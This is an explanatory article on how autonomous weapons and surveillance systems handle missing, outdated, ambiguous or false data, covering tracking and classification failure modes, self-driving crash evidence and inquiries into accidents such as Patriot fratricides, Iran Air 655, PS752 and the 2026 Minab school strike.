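# How autonomous weapons and surveillance systems should act on incomplete information when no human can intervene

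## What it means for a military system to act alone on incomplete information

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and armies now use drones with some of the same abilities. Autonomous surveillance systems carry no weapons, but they too search an area and classify what they find. They then send out a track or an identification that soldiers or other machines may act on.

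Autonomous weapons and surveillance systems depend on data from sensors, maps and radio messages, and in war those data are often missing, old or wrong. In many systems the software can pass a doubtful case to a person. But sometimes no person can be reached in time, because jamming has cut the radio link, the vehicle is under water, or the decision has to be made faster than a human can make it. The system then acts on rules and training that people fixed beforehand, without knowing what situation it would face.

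### Who picks the target

Most official definitions classify a weapon by who chooses its targets. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, and steer the weapon in the last seconds. In an autonomous weapon, the software also selects the targets. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without waiting for approval, but that a person can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the operator lacks a working link to the weapon or enough time to use it, the weapon is in practice unsupervised.

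The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, although the operator cannot be certain what will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. Crews are supposed to use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be there. Even these semi-autonomous weapons therefore rely on an assumption about what the missile will find, which nobody has confirmed by observation.

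In September 2026, a United Nations expert group meeting under a treaty on conventional weapons agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses the text. The characterisation covers any combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record that the test is a system's capability, not the purpose of its design. A system that picks its own targets from a class set by humans is covered. The text is a description and not yet law, since the review conference in November gave no mandate for a treaty, as reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate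 on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Sari points to the phrase "operating together", which describes the system's components. In a network, one sensor may detect a candidate target, another component may validate it and a third may carry out the attack, and these roles can change with the circumstances. When information is incomplete, one component may treat another's guess as an observation.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that the American and UN definitions are far too broad. The American one covers old missile interceptors and even landmines. This breadth does little harm when the problem is acting on poor information, and the landmine is a useful extreme case because it has a trigger but no way to check what set it off. (The US directive excludes mines and unarmed platforms, so its rules don't cover a drone used only for surveillance.) Another of the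 paper's objections matters more here. On a strict reading, a definition based on what a weapon "can" do would exclude any weapon that is temporarily malfunctioning, including one with a blinded sensor, which is exactly the kind a reviewer has to worry about. To keep such weapons in the definition, the paper adds the condition "if properly functioning".

### From sensor reading to action

An autonomous system runs through a cycle of sensing, identifying, deciding and acting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a future air-to-air missile that works this way. After launch, the missile turns on its seeker, which collects images or signals from the sky ahead. A computer-vision algorithm searches them for a target. If it finds one, the missile steers towards the target and destroys it. The decision to steer towards a target usually follows a rule with several conditions, such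 as a close enough match and a location inside the permitted area. In a surveillance system, the last step is a report instead of an attack. The cycle then starts again with new data, if there are any.

The algorithm searches for a target profile, the set of sensor signatures that the system treats as marking a target. For the Israeli Harpy drone, the profile is the emission of an enemy radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon from the early 1990s. Profiles can also describe people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban weapons that use such profiles, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes a draft of the ban.

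A target profile describes how a target appears to a sensor. Even with perfect sensors, a system must infer that something matching the profile is a target, because the signal may not show whether a truck still serves an army or a soldier is trying to surrender. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike.

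### Why no human may be available

The war in Ukraine has made jamming a familiar reason for a military system to lose contact with its operator. One side floods the radio frequencies that the other side's drones use, and the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Distance can also disrupt contact, because a signal sent beyond the horizon usually needs a relay or a satellite, which adds delay and can fail. Seawater blocks most radio waves within a short depth, and although sound travels under water, it carries data slowly and in small amounts. Sometimes a system or its operator stays silent deliberately, because a transmission can reveal the sender's position.

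An attack can also move too fast for a human to respond, even when the communications link works. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range, normally fires under direct human control. Horowitz explains that when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could.

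Horowitz, whose former office in the Pentagon rewrote the US directive, points out that it requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, not a "human in the loop". A commander can exercise that judgement before launch. In his example, the missile cannot be called back. This is a coherent account of responsibility, but it means that the human judgement rests on what people knew at launch and the machine has to respond to any later changes on its own.

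Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how forces divide work between operators and software when they expect to lose the radio link. According to Just Security, the operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each quadcopter also had software that let it correct its flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Under the American definitions, this was probably still semi-autonomous because people had chosen the target groups. But a drone that had lost its signal had only its camera and stored instructions to rely on for the last stretch of its flight.

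Russia's V2U, a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it, seems to go further. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. That description comes from Russia's enemy in the war, so it should be treated with some caution. Both designs respond to electronic warfare, whose disruption of remotely piloted systems Horowitz counts among the reasons that AI-guided weapons have become necessary.

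### Five kinds of gap

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave an early and full account of the problem. An autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data engineers used to develop and test it. When any of these conditions fails, there is a gap, meaning that information the system needs for a decision is missing, out of date, ambiguous or false.

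In the simplest case, the system is missing data. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel gives the example of a weapon that is meant to attack only other machines but ends up targeting people after gathering incomplete data about a building.

Information that was correct when it was collected can be out of date by the time a weapon acts on it. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and a tank the drones find may or may not be one the commander chose. In an ICRC example with worse consequences, a civilian bus carries troops for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike.

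Ambiguous information fits more than one reading. In a video from October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that he said could tell military from civilian vehicles. Popular Science reports that the algorithm in the video marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

False information comes from a fault or from an opponent. An autonomous scout might get its location from a nearby mobile phone mast where an enemy has planted false data, and so mark the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

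The last kind is the out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the data a system was trained and tested on. A camera trained in the glare of an American desert missile range may misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, even though the camera is working properly and nobody is trying to deceive it.

Software can detect some of these gaps more easily than others. It can easily detect an empty data field, and it can use a time stamp to identify an old sighting if someone has set an age limit. Planted data may look flawless because an opponent designed them to pass as real, and an image unlike those in the training data can still produce a confident label. One kind of gap can also lead to another. When jamming blocks a drone's satellite position, for example, the drone may continue from its last known position, replacing a missing value with an outdated one.

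### Failures that are certain but unforeseen

Holland Michel's title refers to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Battlefields are harsh and changeable, and opponents work to make them more so. Real data will therefore always vary more than the limited sample that engineers used to build and check a system. Some inputs will fall outside that sample, and some of those will cause errors. Nobody can list these errors in advance, because the sample did not contain the inputs that cause them.

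Two examples in Popular Science show why this matters to soldiers. If testing reveals that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and that error never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

How far this sets autonomous weapons apart is disputed. In the press release from UNIDIR (2021), Holland Michel grants that all complex weapons fail but calls autonomous systems unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Horowitz sees less of a difference, since every weapon has some accidents and he thinks testing and review can hold autonomous weapons to the same minimal risk. He adds, as a rule of thumb, that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, so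 aircraft and ships are easier cases than a ground vehicle, which may encounter many kinds of circumstances and targets. The two positions are closer than they look, because data vary less on a clean battlefield. Neither author gives failure rates. The sampling argument shows that surprises will happen, but not whether they will be rare enough to accept.

### Acting, holding or looking again

A system that meets a gap can act on an assumption, hold, or seek more information. Each can do harm.

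A system acts on an assumption when it treats something it has not observed as true, for example that any tank in the search area belongs to the formation the commander picked. If the assumption is wrong, the system may attack a person or object that the humans responsible did not mean to attack, which is called an unintended engagement. Surveillance systems can cause the same harm indirectly. Holland Michel describes a reconnaissance drone that, because of bad data, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers relying on that rating might not know it was faulty and might have no time to check.

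Holding means refraining from an attack, or from reporting a firm identification, because the evidence is insufficient. This is often the safer course against a doubtful target in a town, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. A ship's gun that holds fire as a missile approaches leaves the crew exposed, and a surveillance system that withholds an uncertain warning may let a patrol walk into an ambush. The US directive recognizes this danger. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and it expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

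A system can seek more information by making another pass, using a second sensor or waiting for the link to return. All of these take time, during which earlier observations become outdated and the target or nearby civilians may move. A drone that circles is easier to shoot down, and one that switches on a radar or radio reveals its position. The extra data may also not help. A second look at the radiators through the same infrared sensor shows the same warm shapes, and software that counts it as independent confirmation will assign higher confidence to the same mistake.

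## How systems fill gaps in their data

Assumptions often enter an autonomous system through ordinary software that must produce an output even when its input is incomplete. A tracker must give a position, a classifier a label, and a rule a yes or no. The next program receives a guess in the same format as a measurement, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two unless the designers added a marker.

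### Predicting a target between detections

A tracker links successive detections of an object into one path. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. First it predicts where the object will be next from its last estimated position and speed, and widens the margin of error to account for the added uncertainty. Then it sets its new estimate between the prediction and a new detection, closer to whichever is more reliable.

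If cloud, a building or a blurred frame hides the object, the filter has no detection to use in the second step. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026), a study of tracking small drones with a thermal camera, uses a common remedy called coasting. The tracker skips the second step and uses the prediction as its estimate, while the margin of error keeps growing.

Suppose that at the last detection a tracker has a truck's position with a typical error of 10 m and its speed with a typical error of 2 m/s, and that the truck keeps moving steadily. After *t* seconds the speed error has added 2*t* metres of doubt. If the two errors are independent, they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

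position error = √(10² + (2*t*)²)

The table also shows the chance that the truck is within 30 m of the predicted point, assuming the error is the same in both horizontal directions and follows a bell curve.

| Time since last detection | Position error | Chance the truck is within 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 99% |
| 10 s | 22 m | 59% |
| 30 s | 61 m | 11% |
| 60 s | 120 m | 3% |
| 120 s | 240 m | under 1% |

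The predicted point is a pair of coordinates that looks as precise after two minutes as it did at the start. If the next program receives only this point and checks for civilians within 30 m of it, after half a minute it will be checking the wrong place about nine times in ten.

The tracker must also determine whether a vehicle that comes back into view is the same truck. According to *Enhanced Kalman with Adaptive Appearance Motion SORT* (2024), many trackers match new detections to the predicted position and ignore the uncertainty around it. With a fixed search radius, the real truck may fall outside and start a new track, while another vehicle near the predicted point may be assigned the old one, along with any "hostile" label attached to it. Accounting for the uncertainty is better but can also cause errors. *3D Multi-Object Tracking Based on Uncertainty-Guided Data Association* (2023)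 shows that the area in which a track accepts detections grows while the track goes without them, so it can absorb an object that should have started a new track. The paper addresses this by penalizing matches with uncertain tracks.

Even the growing margin of error depends on the assumption of steady motion. If the truck was travelling at 15 m/s and stopped just after the last detection, it is 450 m from the predicted point after 30 seconds, while the formula still gives an error of 61 m. Kalman filters include a term for unpredictable motion, but an engineer has to choose its size, usually based on ordinary driving, and a driver who has just heard a drone may drive differently.

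### Choosing among known classes

Most image classifiers end with a calculation called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into scores that look like probabilities. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) gives the formula. For class *j*, with raw output *o*ⱼ, the score is

score of class *j* = exp(*o*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*o*ᵢ) over all known classes

The scores always add up to one, so the formula divides all the probability among the classes that the designers listed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls this the closed set assumption and gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which works as if no other animals existed.

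Suppose a classifier whose only classes are tank, truck and bus is shown a combine harvester, and its raw outputs are 2 for tank, −1 for truck and −2 for bus. The exponentials of these outputs are 7.39, 0.37 and 0.14, and dividing each by their total, 7.89, gives "tank" a score of 94%. This score means only that the harvester looked more like a tank than like a truck or a bus. Subtracting ten from each raw output would leave the scores unchanged, because the division cancels anything the three outputs have in common. It therefore also removes any sign in their shared level that the object resembled none of the classes. A weapon with a rule to engage above 90% would treat the harvester as a tank.

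*Recognition Awareness* (2021) interprets the score as the probability that an object belongs to a class, given that it belongs to one of the known classes. The probability that the object really is a tank is therefore the score multiplied by the chance that it belongs to any known class, which the classifier does not supply. If that chance is 20%, the harvester's 94% falls to 19%.

Researchers have known for years that image classifiers can assign an object to a known class when it belongs to none of them. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting low scores helped somewhat, but that images that looked nothing like a class could still score highly for it. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) tested classifiers on a large public collection of photographs and found that they gave many objects of unknown classes a very high probability of belonging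 to a known one. This was worst where the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones. That is a problem for target recognition, where the objects most likely to cause errors are civilian vehicles that resemble military ones.

Adding a class for "anything else" helps only partly, because training examples can cover only some of the unlimited number of unknown classes. Separate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also miss some of these inputs.

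### Reading silence as a fact

Air defences commonly send aircraft a coded radio signal, and friendly aircraft carry a transponder that replies to it. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder, the wrong code or a blocked antenna, and a civilian aircraft has no military code to send. A system that treats every aircraft that doesn't reply as hostile can therefore misidentify friendly and civilian aircraft, and mistakes of this kind have killed friendly aircrews.

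A rule that treats silent aircraft as hostile becomes less reliable as more replies fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of every 100 aircraft are hostile and never reply, and that replies from the other 95 fail 5% of the time. About five harmless aircraft will then be silent, so only about half of the silent aircraft are hostile. If jamming raises the failure rate to 40%, 38 harmless aircraft are silent, and only 12% of the silent aircraft are hostile. If jamming blocks every reply, the figure drops to 5%, which is the base rate (the share of all aircraft the system meets that are hostile). Silence then gives the system no help in identifying hostile aircraft. The rule is least reliable under heavy jamming, when an operator is also least likely to be reachable.

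A system can treat each missed detection as partial evidence that a target is gone. The tracker in *Multi-Base Station Cooperative Sensing with AI-Aided Tracking* (2023) reduces the weight of a possible target each time the sensors fail to detect it, by a factor tied to the chance that the target is still there. With a factor of 0.8, one missed detection leaves 80% of the original weight, and five in a row leave about a third. This makes sense only if the sensor would probably have detected the target had it been present. When smoke covers a camera, the missed detections result from the smoke and don't show that the target has gone. A tracker with no input on the sensor's condition will keep reducing the weight and eventually delete a real object.

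Surveillance systems can make the same mistake by recording a street as empty when they failed to detect the people on it. A drone that detects nobody under a tree canopy provides little evidence that nobody is there, but a map that shows only "persons detected: 0" makes the area look empty.

### Old records and repeated reports

A stored target list goes out of date because it does not update when targets move. Time stamps and an age limit help, but a single limit for the whole list is not enough because entries go out of date at different speeds. A bridge stays in place for decades, while a radar mounted on a truck may be gone within an hour.

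A record may also contain a judgement that is no longer recognisable as one. In *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for UNIDIR, Kostopoulos (2019) warns against treating military data as objective facts, because people choose what to collect and how to process it. An entry reading "vehicle depot, military" may rest on one analyst's uncertain reading of one photograph, and that uncertainty has usually been lost by the time a weapon uses the entry.

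Repeated reports can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one in ten vehicles in an area is a target, and a sensor is nine times as likely to report "target" when a vehicle is one as when it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report multiplies them by nine, which brings the probability to 50%. A second, independent report multiplies them by nine again and brings the probability to 90%. But if the second report is a copy of the first, the probability is still 50%, and software that counts both as independent will show 90%.

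Networks can easily duplicate reports by accident. For example, one drone sends a track to a command system, which passes it to a second drone, which reports it back under a new number. Attaching the identity of the original observation to every report makes these copies recognisable. Two sensors can also share a weakness without exchanging data, for instance if both get their position from the same satellite signal or were trained to recognise tanks on the same photographs. Shared training data are harder to allow for than copied reports because the amount of overlap is difficult to measure.

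### Evidence from self-driving cars

Armed forces publish little about how their software fails, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, turned to a civilian field with public records. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, drew on an earlier analysis of crashes that companies must report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, when a car's automation was engaged. For California in 2023, the crashes fell into four groups:

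| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning error | 7% |

In some cases, a self-driving car braked hard for an obstacle that apparently wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In others, the car failed to predict what another road user would do because its training data had not prepared it for that behavior. Cars also failed to detect poles, gates and flooded roads, the last because a laser scanner cannot measure the depth of water. In planning errors, the car sensed its surroundings correctly but still chose a bad path, for example around a cyclist.

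The 50% figure is uncertain, as the word "possible" suggests, because it is inferred from rear-end collisions. Human drivers are also hit from behind, in about 30% of crashes by the figure Cummings cites, and a cautious car that brakes for something real can surprise the driver behind. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents a larger NHTSA count, which covers 1,493 crashes nationwide from July 2021 to June 2025. Only 31% of those involving light vehicles were rear-end collisions of any kind. The two datasets differ in place, period and method, so the newer one doesn't refute the older, but 50% is probably too high as a general estimate. The 2023 figures also come from an early stage of Waymo's driverless service, which has expanded rapidly according to the IIHS, an American insurers' research institute.

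A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how several assumptions can combine. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car braked too late, hit her and stopped. It then pulled away towards the kerb with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cummings says the car "forgot" the pedestrian because computer vision has no memory. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for the company and gave a more specific account, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent after the first collision, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. But losing the label didn't cause the dragging, since the car's collision rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The car dragged her because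 the software had her position wrong. The laser scanners detected only a raised leg, and the resulting track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore registered a side impact, and the car pulled over as programmed, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

An error in the stored map then made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place and drove on. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

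The accounts also differ on timing. Cummings writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) writes that 7.7 seconds before impact the car predicted only that the pedestrian would cross its lane. It kept accelerating on the assumption that she would be out of the lane when it arrived, and its collision checker did not predict an impact until 0.41 seconds beforehand. Koopman's version is more reliable on this point. He is critical of the company and advises readers to assume that its reports show it in the best possible light, yet he works from the same timings.

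The same mechanisms apply to weapons. A weapon that uses a neural network to recognise objects and predict movement has to make the same forced choices, and a stored map can mislead it in the same way. Even a working link to remote staff can be too slow. Cruise's staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

These percentages don't apply to autonomous weapons. They are shares of crashes, so they leave out correct detections and false ones that caused no crash, such as when a car braked with nobody close behind. Enemies will also try to deceive a weapon's sensors, which drivers on public roads rarely do to cars. A false detection that makes a car brake could make a weapon attack. Cummings adds that most AI in today's weapons follows written rules instead of learned patterns, so the comparison fits newer designs better than older ones.

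### Safe and dangerous assumptions

Every design relies on assumptions. A measurement is already at least a fraction of a second old when a system acts on it. A tracker that does not predict movement must still do something with a truck it can no longer detect. Keeping the last position assumes that the truck has stopped, and deleting the track assumes that the truck no longer matters. Holding fire assumes that the delay is acceptable. A reviewer can ask how a system handles the assumptions it makes.

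A system should first mark each predicted position as a prediction, record the time and source of the last real observation, and pass this information to every later program along with the coordinates. It also needs a bound on the assumption, such as the growing error in the truck example, and must limit its actions according to that bound. If a task can tolerate an error of 50 m, the formula gives an expiry time of about 24 seconds.

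Civilian trackers already use short expiry limits for their predictions. The tracker in *A New Adaptive Noise Covariance Matrices Estimation and Filtering Method* (2021) keeps predicting for two frames after it loses an object, then deletes the track if nothing matches. In *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking*, accuracy was highest when the tracker predicted through a single missed frame. Neither setting transfers directly to a weapon, because the right limit depends on the frame rate and on how the target moves. Designers must also decide what the system does after a prediction expires. The limit doesn't help if the system replaces a two-minute-old prediction with a two-hour-old target list.

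Finally, the system must let new evidence overturn its assumption. When *Deep LG-Track* (2025) finds a lost object again, it gives the new measurement more weight and the old prediction less, because the prediction's errors build up while the object is lost. The Cruise car had no similar way to revise its finding of a side impact. It kept that finding even though legs were in plain view of a camera, and it stopped only when a mismatch between its wheel speeds put it into a fault mode. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

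A system is safer if it needs strong evidence to drop an assumption that forbids an attack, but only weak evidence to drop one that allows an attack. If it dropped the label "civilian" at the first contrary signal, an enemy could easily plant evidence to trick it into attacking civilians.

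## Accidents in which a gap was filled with a wrong assumption

Inquiries into military accidents have found the errors described in the last section in real operations. The five cases below range from a missile battery that fired by itself to a warning system that could only sound an alarm. People took part in all five, so the cases show how a wrong assumption enters a decision and goes unchallenged. They can't be used to estimate an error rate for autonomous weapons, because inquiries follow disasters and the occasional near miss, and nobody counts the days when a crew made the same assumption and was right.

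### Patriot missiles over Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies objects the radar tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path, and the crew can either approve each launch or let the software fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

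The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery that tracked it did not know what the aircraft was, and its identification signal got no reply. The RAF board of inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the crew. The battery also had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

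Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and limited to the threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not taught them to spot false alarms. They accepted the classification and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

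A reply from the transponder would have corrected the error, and a fuller picture of the airspace might have. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A Patriot unit shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the events in *Army of None* (2018). The unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference between radars. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired two missiles at the false track once the launchers were ready. Their seekers found the F/A-18, and its pilot died. The software had treated a false track as a real missile,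 and the people had wrongly assumed that a launcher at "ready" would wait for their order. A cross-check against other radars could have exposed the first mistake, and a clear indication of the firing mode could have exposed the second.

In 2005, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances for the radars to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

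These figures also show how hard it is to derive an error rate from a real war. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven objects they shot at, or 18%, were friendly. Both calculations are correct, but the rates would not hold in another war, because the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground in 2003 and practically every aircraft a Patriot radar detected was friendly.

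### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The crew did not know what kind of aircraft it was. They assumed it was an Iranian F-14 coming to attack them and shot it down. It was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

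Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, found that one operator had picked up a military identification code and linked it to the airliner. The operator had left the equipment set to listen at the airport as the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member checked a list of airline schedules but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The ship sent radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the crew took the silence as a further sign of hostility.

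Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". They had some reason to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of possible attacks around that weekend. A year earlier, another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, had held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and 37 sailors had died in the attack.

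Part of the error also has a less psychological explanation. Fisher and Kingma, in a 2001 paper on data quality, note that the tracking network had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a different aircraft. Anyone who called up the old number would have read accurate figures for the wrong plane. If someone did, software that was matching tracks as designed helped produce the mistaken belief that the airliner was descending. This doesn't explain the whole error, because the crew also had the correct number and the correct heights.

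The information that would have corrected the mistake was therefore already on the ship, but it was hard to use. The large screens in front of the captain did not show height, so an operator had to read the figures off a small display and compare them over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended changing this.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a highly automated combat system that can be set to fire without a human order. That day, Aegis only tracked and displayed what it detected. The captain had less than four minutes to make the decision, and the crew launched the missiles. O'Connor notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

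### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. That morning an Iranian air-defence unit outside Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

According to the final report of Iran's accident investigators (2021), the unit had moved during the night and its crew had not realigned the radar to north. The system contained a heading, so nothing looked missing, but the heading was false and the radar's bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner therefore appeared in the wrong part of the sky and on the wrong course, where no departing flight should have been.

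The operator reported the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then assumed that the object was a threat and fired. Iran's report adds that the procedures did not allow an operator to fire if they could not reach the centre and had received no order.

Checking the radar's alignment would have corrected the airliner's displayed course, and the command centre could have identified the aircraft if the line to it had been working. The operator also had information unaffected by the false heading, such as the aircraft's height and steady climb. In 2021, a Canadian government team reported no sign that the attack was premeditated but considered the Iranian account badly incomplete. In particular, Iran had not explained why the operator made so little use of the other information, or why the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners. These objections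 are serious because the Iranian investigators were civilians who relied on what the military told them.

The radar and its computer detected and tracked the aircraft automatically. A person classified it as hostile and launched both missiles, about half a minute apart.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, then four more, and gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle their designers had not allowed for.

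Petrov had no second observation. Soviet ground radars could not see a missile until it rose above the horizon, which would take several more minutes. The software treated a bright spot over an American missile field as a rocket. Petrov assumed there was no rocket and reported a malfunction to his superiors. The radars later detected nothing, which confirmed that he was right.

The Soviet government published no inquiry, so this case rests on weaker evidence than the others. The story became known in the 1990s through Petrov's commander, General Yuri Votintsev, and through interviews Petrov gave over the following years. Petrov gave several reasons for his decision: five missiles were far too few for a first strike, the radars had not confirmed anything, and he distrusted a system he thought had entered service too soon. He also said he had put the odds at about even.

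The satellites and the computer raised the alarm without human help, but they could not launch anything. Petrov's task was to pass on an assessment. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war, saying that no decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single source of data. The statement is self-serving, but it fits what historians know of Soviet procedure, which required radar to confirm a satellite warning. Petrov stopped the false alarm at the first of several stages. Nobody can know what would have happened at the later stages if he had reported it as real, at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American attack.

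### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to American Tomahawk cruise missiles and counted more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media have put the toll at 168 or more.

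The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor. The public evidence therefore consists of the UN mission's report and press accounts by journalists who spoke to officials. The most detailed press account is a Bloomberg investigation from September. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates Bloomberg's findings.

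American planners lacked an up-to-date record of the school building. The site had once been part of a military compound next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances separated the school from the compound, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The American databases still listed the site as military. Bloomberg found that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database.

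The assumption was that the old entry was still correct. Nobody had to make it consciously on the day, because the school was already on preselected lists of "verified" targets. Kaine (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary, traces the entry to outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, whose Maven software combines intelligence and helps to draw up target lists, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it.

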